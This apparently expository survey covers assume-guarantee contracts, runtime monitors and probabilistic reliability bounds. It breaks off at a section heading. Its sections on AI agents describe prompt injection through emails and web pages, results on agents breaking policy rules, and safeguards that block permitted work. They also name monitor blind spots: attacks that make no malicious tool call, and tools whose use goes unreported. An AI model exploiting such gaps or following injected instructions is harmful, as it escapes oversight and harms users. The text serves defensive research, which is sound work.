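Dividing a system into components may increase the total work of a proof while making each part small enough for a machine. In a note to colleagues, Lamport rejected the widespread belief that decomposition saves work, writing that "going from closed to open systems always means more work". A closed system includes its own environment, so a proof about it needs no assumptions. Yet Abadi and Lamport reported in 1995 that decomposition had made automated tools usable on proofs that people previously had to guide by hand.

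*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) tested this on protocols for distributed databases. The protocols must be correct for any number of servers, so a tool can't check every state. The usual approach is to find an *inductive invariant*, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the safety property. This formula is hard to find for a large system because every step of every component has to preserve it.

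Dardik and Kang instead look for a separate invariant for each component. The component's own steps must preserve this invariant only while the component's assumption is true. The method uses the basic rule, so the assumptions form a chain rather than a circle. The conjunction of the local invariants is an inductive invariant for the whole system.

One example is two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to commit or abort a transaction. Each database reports to a manager when it is prepared to commit, and may abort on its own only before then. The manager sends "commit" if all the databases are prepared, and "abort" otherwise. The safety property is that no database commits if another aborts.

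In a simplified version with a perfect network, the manager guarantees, without any assumption, that no database receives "commit" until all of them are prepared and that the manager never sends both "commit" and "abort". The databases guarantee that they will agree if the manager behaves this way. In the full protocol, the network can delay, drop or reorder messages. Dardik and Kang treat it as a third component, which relies on a guarantee from the manager and gives a similar one to the databases.

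Endive, an existing tool, took 34.8 seconds to find an invariant for the full protocol. It found the three local invariants in 30.4 seconds when the searches ran in parallel, which is only 13% faster. Running the searches one after another would take 52 seconds, so Lamport was right about the total amount of work in this case.

MongoDB uses a version of Raft in its database. Dardik and Kang divided a formal model of this protocol into three components, which handle elections, the servers' logs and the record of committed entries. Endive found no invariant for the whole protocol, but it found one for the smallest component in about 20 seconds. Dardik and Kang wrote invariants for the other two components by hand, and one for the whole protocol for comparison. The proof for the whole protocol had 1,686 steps, while the proofs for the three components had 372 steps in total.

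The shorter proofs depend on a good choice of assumptions. Dardik and Kang chose the assumptions and divided the systems into components by hand, so some of the savings come from human insight that the step counts don't measure. The assumptions are also useful outside the proofs. For example, the log component assumes that each election period has at most one leader, which the election component guarantees. Developers who want to replace the election method can see from this what the log needs from the new one.

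### Following the chain outwards

After the assumptions that the MongoDB protocol's components make about each other have been discharged, the model still assumes that the set of servers never changes and that a server that fails stops working instead of sending corrupt messages. The election component can't guarantee either of these. Someone has to establish them for the machines that run the database, and also show that the database's code matches the model.

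An assumption about a server depends on assumptions about its operating system, disk and processor. Abadi and Lamport trace such assumptions down to voltages. The designers of a digital circuit assume that each input line carries a 0 or a 1, and the circuit can behave unpredictably if the voltage is halfway between them. They can make whoever builds the neighboring circuit responsible for meeting this assumption, but that circuit depends on assumptions about its own inputs and power supply.

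Some assumptions are about people rather than components. Abadi and Lamport use a keyboard to explain the difference between an assumption and a requirement. A designer can assume that the user never presses two keys at once, but a specification that required the system to ensure this would be impossible to implement, because the system can't stop the user. The assumption can stay in the contract, but no component will discharge it.

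### Who answers for what is left

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to handle these leftover assumptions in a system for AI agents. In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agreement between the two sides, which the paper calls a contract, limits spending to €2,000, allows the agency's agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

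The agency's agent can act only through a program called the Airlock. Each request must include a proof that the action will keep to the agreement in every case that the model of the tool allows. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the request if the proof is invalid. Suppose a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent can't prove that this is allowed, so the Airlock refuses the request, even though it can't recognise malicious emails.

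Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protection the parties want holds from the start of the agreement until it closes, even if the agent is hostile. Lean has checked the proofs in their accompanying code. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's intentions, but it does assume that:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs
- the models of the tools include everything the tools can do
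- the agreement starts within its limits, and the Airlock's own control routine keeps it there
- the Airlock runs as specified
- the Airlock's records describe the world correctly
- the written limits are enough to provide the protection that the parties want
- the agent has no way to act except through the Airlock

Establishing all of this again for every agreement would take a lot of work. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore package tools in reusable modules, each of which comes with guarantees and a list of the conditions they depend on. The payment module, for instance, guarantees that a register contains every payment instruction the provider could act on. This guarantee has conditions on three parts of the system:

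- **The routine** must add each instruction to the register before sending it, because the provider may charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives. Engineers can prove this from the code.
- **The host**, which is the machine that runs the Airlock, must protect the register and keep the payment credentials away from other programs. Engineers can inspect its access permissions.
- **The payment service** must reject instructions that arrive without those credentials, and must not change the terms of the ones it accepts. Evidence for this has to come from the provider.

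To show that spending stays within the budget, the parties also have to assume that the provider never charges more than an instruction allows.

Modules can affect one another, so combining them requires an extra check, which Ciliberto and colleagues compare to rely-guarantee reasoning. For example, a merchant may charge the account for an earlier payment while the booking module is working. This is allowed if the payment module's description of what can happen while it waits includes such charges. If the booking module could cause a change outside that description, the payment module's proof would no longer apply.

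The meaning of a record matters too. An entry in the booking log stays true after a cancellation if it means that the hotel issued a confirmation. If it means that the hotel is still holding the room, a cancellation makes it false even though nobody has changed the log. An agreement that relies on the second meaning needs a commitment from the hotel as well as a correct log.

Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the assumptions in a tree, in which each claim rests on the more specific conditions below it. They use four labels to show how the parties handle a condition:

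| Label | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The claim follows from stated conditions | The routine registers each payment before sending it |
| Assigned responsibility | A named party commits to keeping the condition true | The hotel honours its reservations |
| Mitigation | Tests, checks or monitoring reduce the risk | The Airlock compares a booking response with the request |
| Accepted risk | The parties know of a gap and go ahead anyway | The agreement may omit something they wanted |

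One example of a gap is an agreement that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates to match. The agent could keep to every limit and still arrange a useless trip.

"Assigned responsibility" is the label most likely to create false confidence. If a provider agrees to pay for any overcharge, the family may get its money back, but the promise isn't evidence that the provider's software stays within the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same point. A record should therefore list the responsible party separately from the evidence.

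When something changes, such as a payment provider's access rules, the parties could also use the tree to find every agreement whose proof depends on what changed. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet shown whether, in practice, agents can find the proofs in time or people can write agreements that capture what they want. Their allocation of responsibilities is also only an illustration.

### A record of open assumptions

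Before signing, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest, the parties can record each remaining assumption, who accepts responsibility for it, the available evidence and the agreed response if it fails. The same kind of record works for systems without AI agents. For the car example, it might look like this:

| Assumption | Who discharges it | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported gap is within 1 m of the true gap | The sensor's maker | Tests of the sensor in light rain, with braking up to 7 m/s² | The rain and braking limits, and sensor faults that the tests missed |
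| The follower never brakes harder than 7 m/s² | The follower's designers | A proof that uses the sensor's guarantee up to the previous step | Accuracy of the first reading, and whether the code matches the model |
| Rain stays below 10 mm/h | No component; the operator decides when the car may drive | Weather forecasts for the route | A sudden cloudburst |
| The lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² or rolls backwards | No component; the operator accepts the risk | Braking tests on common cars | Cars with stronger brakes, and hill starts |
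| No third car cuts into the gap | No component; the operator accepts the risk | Traffic recordings from the route | Drivers who change lanes without warning |
| The road has enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² | No component; the operator chooses the roads | Grip measurements on wet and dry surfaces | Ice, spilt oil and worn tyres |

A reviewer can use the last column to look for circular dependencies. Here the first and second rows depend on each other, which is acceptable because both guarantees are safety properties and the braking proof uses only earlier readings. The record should also state which changes to the system require a new check. For example, if the sensor's maker releases a version that tolerates less rain, the operator can see from the first row that the limit in the third row has to change as well.

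## Checking at run time the assumptions that cannot be proved

The car still depends on assumptions about the rain, the road and other drivers that no component can guarantee. It can at least check some of them while it is driving. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it runs and reports when a stated condition becomes false. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, write the combination of a verified component and a monitor as:

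(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm)

The guarantee holds if the assumption does, and a monitor raises an alarm if the assumption fails. The monitor can raise that alarm only if it can observe the violation, and the alarm is useful only if there is still time to respond.

### Building a monitor from an assumption

The simplest monitors compare each measurement with a limit. For the distance sensor's assumption, a rain gauge and a threshold of 10 mm/h are enough. To check an assumption that relates different moments, a monitor also needs memory. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) translates such conditions into finite automata. One of its examples is the rule that a customer-service agent, an AI program that handles requests by calling tools, must not issue a refund before an approval. The automaton starts in a "not approved" state, and an approval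 moves it to "approved", where refunds are acceptable. A refund in the first state moves it permanently to "violated". The monitor only has to store the current state, so the time per check doesn't grow with the number of past events. The same method works for assumptions and guarantees.

A monitor observes only the beginning of a trace. That is enough to detect a violation of a safety property, such as a refund without approval, but not of a liveness property, because the required event could still happen later. For example, Narter and colleagues' emergency-braking contract assumes that the road becomes clear infinitely often, which no finite recording can disprove.

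Monitors therefore need more than two verdicts. Xiao and colleagues use four: permanently true, permanently false, true so far, and false so far. "The customer eventually gets a confirmation" is false so far after the refund, until the agent sends the confirmation. If the session ends first, the verdict becomes permanently false. A car or a power station has no such end point, so engineers have to add a deadline. "The road is never blocked for more than ten minutes at a time" is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the ten minutes are up. However, this assumption is stronger than the one without a deadline, and the monitor will raise an alarm over an eleven-minute blockage even if the component could have waited for twenty.

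Zech and David (2026), in *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services*, give all their assumptions time limits. A digital twin is a computer model kept up to date with measurements from a real object, here a building. A service that forecasts the building's energy use assumes that the latest occupant count is at most 5 minutes old, the weather data are at most 15 minutes old, and at least 90% of the occupancy data for the last 15 minutes are available. A program can check all three before each forecast. Without these checks, the service would keep forecasting from stale data. The guarantee, that the forecast is at least 95% accurate, is harder to monitor because its accuracy is unknown until the building has used the energy.

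Other assumptions have no deadline problem but concern quantities that are hard to measure. A car travelling at a steady speed uses little of the road's grip, so its movement does not show whether it could brake at 4 m/s². A monitor must rely on indirect signs such as temperature, rain or slipping wheels, and it will miss a patch of oil. In the TaxiNet study, the aircraft's true position was similarly hard to measure, so the researchers also computed a stricter assumption about the network's estimates alone.

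### What reaches the monitor

Even if a sensor measures the right quantity, other software may change the data before the monitor receives them. Sokolsky and colleagues show this with a short program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. Each line of data should contain one point's time, latitude and longitude. The times must never go backwards, and the coordinates must be within their usual ranges.

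The program reads its input through a standard library, and the monitor checks the values the library returns. Sokolsky and colleagues assume that engineers can't modify the library, so the monitor has no access to the raw input. They wrote two versions of the program. The first reads one number at a time and treats each group of three numbers as a point. The library skips line breaks, so neither this program nor its monitor can detect where a line ends. The second version reads a whole line and takes the first three numbers from it. Both versions are correct for input in the specified format, and both get the same monitor.

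The researchers then considered two changes to the input:

| Change to the input | First version (number by number) | Second version (line by line) |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds altitude to each point | Reads the altitude as the next time; the monitor soon raises repeated alarms | Ignores the altitude; correct result |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct result | Reads only the first point; wrong result and no alarm |

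The bottom right case is the dangerous one because the monitor detects no error. The program reads only one point and ignores the rest of the journey, but that point has a valid time and valid coordinates. A field at the end of the input containing the number of points would reveal the error, but someone has to think of adding it.

Sokolsky and colleagues therefore verify the monitor before use. They add the library's behaviour to the monitor's automaton and check that the result accepts every input the contract allows. Both versions pass, so neither raises false alarms, but they could still miss violations. Engineers could in principle calculate which invalid inputs the monitor accepts, but Sokolsky and colleagues have no general way to tell which of these are harmful. A monitor placed behind faulty interface code, like the code in Fonseca and colleagues' study, also receives the errors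 that code introduces.

### Checking that the real system still fits the model

For a system that moves, engineers also assume that its motion follows the equations in the proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor for this assumption from the verified model. The paper's running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, which is negative when water drains out. The proof shows that the level stays between 0 and the maximum m as long as the controller never sets f above (m − x)/ε.

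The monitor compares two successive measurements. With x for the earlier level, x⁺ for the current one, f⁺ for the chosen flow and t⁺ for the time between them, it checks that:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and now contains 9, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The inflow may be at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.4, the tank should contain 9.8 litres after 2 seconds. A reading of 9.95 litres violates the second condition because water is arriving faster than the model allows, even though the tank has not overflowed. A monitor that checked only the safety condition would not raise an alarm until the tank overflowed.

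ModelPlex obtains these conditions by using a theorem prover to try to prove that the model can always get from the earlier measurement to the later one. The prover can't prove this, but it works through the model's loop, choices and differential equation until only arithmetic remains, and that arithmetic is the monitor. While the system runs, the monitor inserts the measured values, which completes the proof for that run. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and passes the check at every step, its current state is safe. They also point out that a person could easily get the conditions wrong, for example by requiring that the clock read zero because the model resets it in every cycle.

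Li and colleagues' formula for operational guarantees includes the model's faithfulness in the assumption A. ModelPlex can't establish that the model will be faithful in all future runs, but it tests whether it is in the current one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the outcome as a proof about the real system, where engineers complete part of the proof in advance and the monitors supply the rest during operation. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the executable program. Safety then depends on how faithfully the model describes the physical environment, which verified monitors check at run time. The researchers tested the result on commodity robot hardware.

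A real tank would never satisfy the exact equation, because sensors are imprecise and valves do not deliver exactly the flow the controller requests. Engineers have to build these errors into the model and prove it safe again, or the monitor will raise alarms constantly. If alarms are still frequent after that, Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model.

With this approach, nobody has to list everything that could go wrong with the tank, because a leak, a stuck valve and a forgotten second inlet all lead to an unexpected water level. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems where sensors can't measure every quantity in the model, and its monitors also detect violations by their physical effects. But a monitor of this kind can't detect a problem that doesn't affect a measured quantity, such as poisoned water flowing in at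 the right rate.

### Assigning the fault

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, someone has to find out whether to repair the component or look for the cause in its surroundings. Graebener and colleagues' three verdicts help with this once a recording is finished, but while the system is still running, some assumptions and guarantees remain undecided. Xiao and colleagues therefore use one automaton for the assumption and another for the guarantee, and base the verdict on permanent violations:

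- **Active:** neither the assumption nor the guarantee is permanently broken, though the component may still owe a response.
- **Guarantee broken (fail):** the guarantee is permanently broken and the assumption is not, so the fault is in the component.
- **Assumption broken (idle):** the assumption is permanently broken, so the contract no longer requires anything of the component, and the search starts with its surroundings.

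Under these definitions, a broken assumption can excuse a failure that came before it. Suppose the follower hits the lead car while every assumption holds, and a second later the lead car rolls backwards, which the follower's contract assumes will never happen. The verdict changes from "fail" to "idle", and anyone who reads only the final verdict will conclude that the follower did nothing wrong. Abadi and Lamport's rule prevents this by requiring a guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. A monitor can follow the same rule by recording whether the assumption or the guarantee broke first. Xiao and colleagues' monitor in effect does this when it is blocking actions, because it intervenes at the first violation.

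If a system consists of several programs on different machines, each program can have its own monitor. *Who is to Blame?* (Ahrendt, Henrio and Oortwijn, 2019) uses the example of a bank whose customers must log in before they withdraw money. The monitor on the bank's server has two error states. It enters "my fault" if the server accepts a second login from a customer who is already logged in, and "not my fault" if a client program tries to withdraw money without a login. In the second case, the client's own monitor also enters an error state. The two monitors can therefore locate the fault without exchanging messages, provided that the client guarantees everything the server assumes, which Ahrendt and colleagues had to check by hand.

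The method was also applied to a network of computers that jointly store a table of data and pass requests to their neighbours. If a request goes wrong, each computer on the route can classify the error as its own or someone else's, and an engineer can follow these verdicts to the computer that caused it. But a monitor can't distinguish another program's error from a communication error. If the network delivered a customer's logout twice, for instance, the bank's monitor would classify the error as someone else's, even though the client had sent the logout only once. An engineer would have to compare the client's and the bank's monitors to see that neither program was at fault.

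Recording every variable in a large system may be impractical. Engineers can also use Graebener and colleagues' method for tracing failures to determine in advance which variables they need to record to assign the fault. If no data are available from inside a group of components, they can treat the group as one component and look inside only if the fault turns out to be there.

### Taking over in time

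Knowing who caused a violation doesn't prevent an accident, so the usual response is to switch to a simpler backup controller. Simplex, a design from the 1990s, does this by having a trusted controller take over from a more capable but unverified one. ModelPlex uses the same arrangement, with two further monitors. One checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden command with one that engineers have proved safe. The other predicts whether the system could become unsafe before the next measurement if it deviates from the model by up to a stated amount. When the 10-litre tank contains 9 litres, the exact model allows an inflow of 0.5 litres per second for 2 seconds. If the real inflow may exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could make the tank overflow, so the second monitor rejects any command above 0.4.

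This prediction requires a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible without one. The monitor can still detect a deviation beyond that limit at the next measurement, but the backup may then be too late.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching a system off may not be safe, since a self-driving car still needs a controller while it is moving. They propose backup systems, possibly at several levels, that meet a smaller safety specification and rely on weaker assumptions about the environment. The backup for a car that follows traffic might guarantee only that the car stops in its lane without hitting anything.

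The backup also needs enough time. Counting from the moment the assumption fails, the condition is:

time to detect + time to take over + time for the backup to work < time until harm

Suppose a cloudburst makes the follower's distance sensor report gaps that are too long. The car also has a radar that works in any weather, and a monitor compares the two. It takes 0.3 seconds to detect a disagreement and hand control to a backup that uses only the radar. In the worst case, the sensor fails just as the lead car starts to brake, and the main controller accelerates for those 0.3 seconds. The backup then takes the usual 1.0 second to react, which brings the total reaction time to 1.3 seconds. At 72 km/h, this raises the gap required by the safe-distance formula from 56.5 m to about 66.5 m. A follower that still kept 56.5 m could hit the stationary lead car at about 9 m/s (32 km/h), even though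 the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. The car therefore has to keep the extra 10 m in all weather, because it can't create that space after the alarm.

A backup may also avoid one assumption by relying more heavily on another. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the backup could brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4. Even with a total reaction time of 1.3 seconds, it would then need a gap of only about 44 m. But this assumes the road has enough grip for braking at 7 m/s². If the grip allows only 5 m/s², the backup needs nearly 59 m, and a car that kept 56.5 m will crash.

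The backup must at least not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Ariane 5's back-up unit depended on the same assumption as the main unit. In the car example, heavy rain could affect both the distance sensor and the grip the backup needs to stop the car. A list of each controller's assumptions, like the record in the previous section, makes such overlaps easier to find.

For violations that no monitor detects, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system only for a limited period. When the period ends, the system must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This limits how long an unnoticed violation can last, but it does not prevent harm before the period ends.

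### Monitors for language-model agents

Runtime monitoring suits AI agents because it is hard to prove anything about a language model's behaviour but easy to inspect the tool calls through which it acts. Xiao and colleagues built a monitor called ContrAgent that checks each call before the tool runs. If a contract limits refunds to $42 and the agent requests $50, the monitor blocks the request and reports the rule to the agent. Assumptions concern what the agent receives, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The monitor can withhold a tool's result that violates an assumption, but it can't undo any action the tool has already taken.

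The researchers wrote the contracts with the help of a language model, and people reviewed them. The monitor checks traces without a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. They tested the monitor on four benchmarks, which mostly measure whether the agent keeps its guarantees and provide little evidence of how often its environment breaks an assumption.

The first benchmark, SOPBench, consists of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The rules permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The agent was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each area:

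| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled safely | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The other two safeguards made the agent safer mainly by also blocking permitted work. The difference grew with the number of rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, an agent with the rules in its prompt completed only 18% of its permitted work. With a weaker version of Gemini, the safety score for rules in the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's remained at 98%.

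To measure false alarms, Xiao and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 language models. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe sessions for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the worst one. It also missed about a quarter of the unsafe sessions. The 98% in the table is higher because it also counts forbidden tasks that the agent declined without any help. Almost all the missed sessions broke rules that the contracts didn't cover. Replacing the monitor's most influential test with a perfect one raised the share of unsafe sessions it caught only from 75.1% to 75.4%.

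AgentDojo, the second benchmark, tests attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The monitor blocks actions such as sending a message if the recipient's address comes from a tool's output and is not among the legitimate recipients for the task. On recorded attacks against 22 models, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly interfered with 0.8% of legitimate tasks. The list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company wouldn't have for its customers' requests. A second set of contracts reduced the success rate to 1.7%, but the researchers derived those contracts from the same attacks they tested them on.

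Of the attacks that the first set of contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor that checks only tool calls can't detect them. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it give the attacker's answer in its reply. The other 18% used tool calls that contained only legitimate values.

On the third benchmark, R-Judge, the monitor had to identify the unsafe sessions among 571 recorded agent sessions. It found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. It scored 91.8% on the benchmark's measure combining these two rates, compared with about 89% for people. A system that uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases did better. According to Xiao and colleagues, the sessions their monitor missed were unsafe because of their meaning, which a check of tool calls can't assess.

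The fourth, τ²-bench, normally scores only whether a customer-service task ends with the correct database entries. The researchers added 37 rules from the companies' policies and examined how agents reached the result. Depending on the area, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, but for every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. In nearly all its successful sessions, it broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks correctly in the three areas. A count of violations therefore depends heavily on which rules someone wrote down and whether they matter equally.

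The models in these tests are one or more generations old, and current ones would probably break fewer rules without a monitor. Whatever the model, the monitor still depends on its input. Xiao and colleagues assume that the software around the agent reports every event faithfully, and they leave it to others to protect the reporting channel. If an agent could act through a tool whose use the software doesn't report, the monitor would have no event to check and every contract would remain active.

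## Putting a probability on assumptions that may fail

No monitor can check every assumption, and some violations happen too fast for a backup to help. For example, the car's operator accepts the risk that the car ahead will brake harder than 8 m/s². Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how often such braking happens. Engineers can therefore estimate how likely each assumption is to hold and use those estimates to calculate how likely the guarantee is to hold.

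### Several assumptions at once

If a proof shows that a guarantee G follows from an assumption A, then G is at least as probable as A. It may be more probable, because a system can stay safe by luck after an assumption fails. If G depends on several assumptions, the probability that they all hold is at least:

1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ)

Here q₁ is the probability that the first assumption fails, q₂ the probability that the second fails, and so on. Therefore, if five assumptions each hold with probability 0.99, all five hold with probability at least 0.95.

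This result, known as the union bound, does not require the assumptions to be independent. The exact probability is 0.95 if no two of them ever fail together, about 0.951 if they are independent, and 0.99 if they always fail together. So for a few reliable assumptions, assuming independence would barely improve the bound. For a hundred assumptions of the same reliability, independence would give 0.37, while the union bound gives a useless 0.

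Engineers can also use the bound to divide a target among components. Hampus and Nyberg, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, give the example of a system whose probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05. If the system has five components and becomes unsafe only when one of them breaks its contract, keeping each component's probability of breaking its contract below 0.01 over the same period meets the target.

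A more precise calculation is possible if engineers know how the failures are related. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care-home robot directed by a language model. One layer of software checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The second checks that the robot's surroundings are within the conditions it was certified for, and the third controls its movements. The first layer's guarantee is the second layer's assumption, and the second layer's guarantee is the third layer's assumption. With U, O and F for the three guarantees:

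Pr(safe) = Pr(U) × Pr(O given U) × Pr(F given U and O)

Suppose the guarantees U, O and F each hold in 95% of all runs. By the union bound, all three hold together with probability at least 0.85. If O holds in 98% of the runs where U holds, and F holds in 99% of the runs where both U and O hold, the chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.92. The chain rule is exact, but it requires measuring O only on runs where U holds, and F only on runs where both U and O hold.

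### Small errors over many steps

A world model can also be wrong at any step of a long run. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an AI system that provably meets its specification for n steps relative to its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they conclude that the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.37. A controller that takes ten steps per second reaches 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. To keep the probability at 0.99 for that long, ε would have to be about one in a million. TaxiNet's probability of violating its assumption tends to 1 over long runs for the same reason.

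The formula holds only if ε bounds the probability of an error at each step, given everything that has happened so far. An average error rate isn't enough. Suppose the model makes exactly one error in a run of 10,000 steps, and the error is equally likely to occur at any step. The probability of an error at any particular step is then 0.0001, but the probability of finishing the run without an error is 0, not 0.37. If the model has been right for the first 9,999 steps, it is certain to be wrong at the last one, so 0.0001 is not a valid bound there.

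The formula can also be too pessimistic. A wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, and errors often come in clusters. If fog makes the model wrong for an hour at a time, most runs may contain no errors. The formula can be too optimistic if conditions change, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that designers should assume they will, because powerful AI is likely to create situations that have never occurred before. A value of ε measured in the first month may then be too low a year later.

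### What "95% satisfied" can mean

Suppose engineers test an automatic emergency brake whose contract assumes that an obstacle is in the car's path and guarantees that the car stops in time. An obstacle appears in 10% of the test runs, and the brake fails in half of those. Three different probabilities describe this result:

| Probability | Value |
|---|---|
| The contract is satisfied (A implies G) | 0.95 |
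| The guarantee holds, given that the assumption does | 0.5 |
| The guarantee holds, whether or not the assumption does | Between 0.05 and 0.95 |

The first value is high because the 90% of runs without an obstacle all count as satisfying the contract. A driver who meets an obstacle cares about the second value. The third depends on what happens outside the assumption, which the contract leaves open. The first two are related by:

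Pr(A implies G) = 1 − Pr(A) × (1 − Pr(G given A))

Anyone who reports the first value should therefore also report how often the assumption held. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a 95% result means that the brake is good or that obstacles were rare. The result also doesn't apply where obstacles are more common. If one appeared in every run, the same brake would satisfy its contract only half the time.

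### Contracts that include a probability distribution

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, add probabilities to the contracts described earlier. They divide the inputs a component doesn't control into two groups. The contract gives a probability distribution for the first group, which may include random faults, while the second can behave in any way. A component satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the component keeps its guarantee whatever the other inputs do. As in the first row of the table above, a run that violates the assumption counts as satisfying the contract.

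The probability distribution is part of the contract, not the component, so a carmaker can tell a supplier how often each fault will occur and ask for a part that satisfies the contract in 90% of runs. If faults turn out to be more frequent, the carmaker's figures were incorrect, and the supplier may have done nothing wrong.

If one component satisfies its contract with level β₁ and another with level β₂, the combined system satisfies the composed contract with level β₁ × β₂. The two components must have separate random inputs, which the rule assumes are independent. Neither component may control an input that is random for the other. The rule therefore doesn't apply directly to two sensors affected by the same rain.

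Delahaye and Caillaud also show what to do when an assumption turns out to be false. In their example, two suppliers build parts of a system on the assumption that a certain fault never occurs, and the customer later learns that it can. The customer can estimate γ, the probability that the system is safe given that it satisfies the old composed contract, instead of writing new contracts. If both suppliers achieved a level of 0.99 and γ is 0.98, the system is safe with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.96.

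These levels measure reliability, the probability that a whole run stays within the guarantee. The 2008 report left out availability, the share of time a system works correctly, because its authors found no way to calculate it component by component. A follow-up article, *Probabilistic contracts*, covers both and shows how to reduce the checks to standard verification problems.

### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

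The levels have to come from somewhere, and different components may need different kinds of evidence. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines three kinds. For each contract, the tool records a lower bound on the probability that A implies G, and how confident the user can be in that bound:

- **Proof:** If Lean accepts a proof of the contract, the probability is 1.
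- **Test:** The tool runs simulations in randomly chosen surroundings and calculates the bound from the number of successes.
- **Assumption:** The user enters a probability and a confidence level, based for example on a manufacturer's specification.

The confidence level accounts for the chance that a series of tests succeeds by luck. At 99.9% confidence, at most one series in a thousand would produce a bound that is too high. Showing at this confidence level that a contract holds with probability at least 0.999 takes about 6,900 simulations with no failures.

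ScenicProver combines two contracts with bounds p₁ and p₂ using the union bound, which gives p₁ + p₂ − 1 and doesn't require their failures to be independent. It multiplies the two confidence levels, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

The main case study is an automatic emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within a given error, so is the median, whatever the camera reports, because the median can't be above both of their readings or below both.

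Both manufacturers' conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes. ScenicProver counts these scenes as successes for the perception system without running them, so it can spend all its simulation time on the other 65%. The engineers also proved that the controller brakes when the measured distance is too short, and they assumed that full braking has at least a 99% probability of slowing the car as expected.

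With the manufacturers' guarantees, the tool showed after eight hours of simulation that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Without them, it could show only 91.55% in the same time. Both results have a confidence of 99.8%. With the guarantees, the tool took 15 minutes to exceed 91.55%.

Vin and colleagues also tested a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The assumptions and proofs covered the 53% of scenes with good reception and light wind. After eight hours, the bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9% confidence. This roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. An AI coding tool wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, whereas the engineers had spent a long time writing the braking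 system's proofs by hand.

Both gains depend on trusting the sensor makers' specifications. If the radar and laser missed their specifications in 2% of the scenes within their rated conditions, and every miss led to a failure, the braking system's bound would be about 0.7 percentage points too high. Vin and colleagues state that their test results apply only to the simulated system, and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. A manufacturer would need evidence that 35% of actual driving, not just of the simulated scenes, meets both sensors' conditions.

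### Estimating confidence during a run

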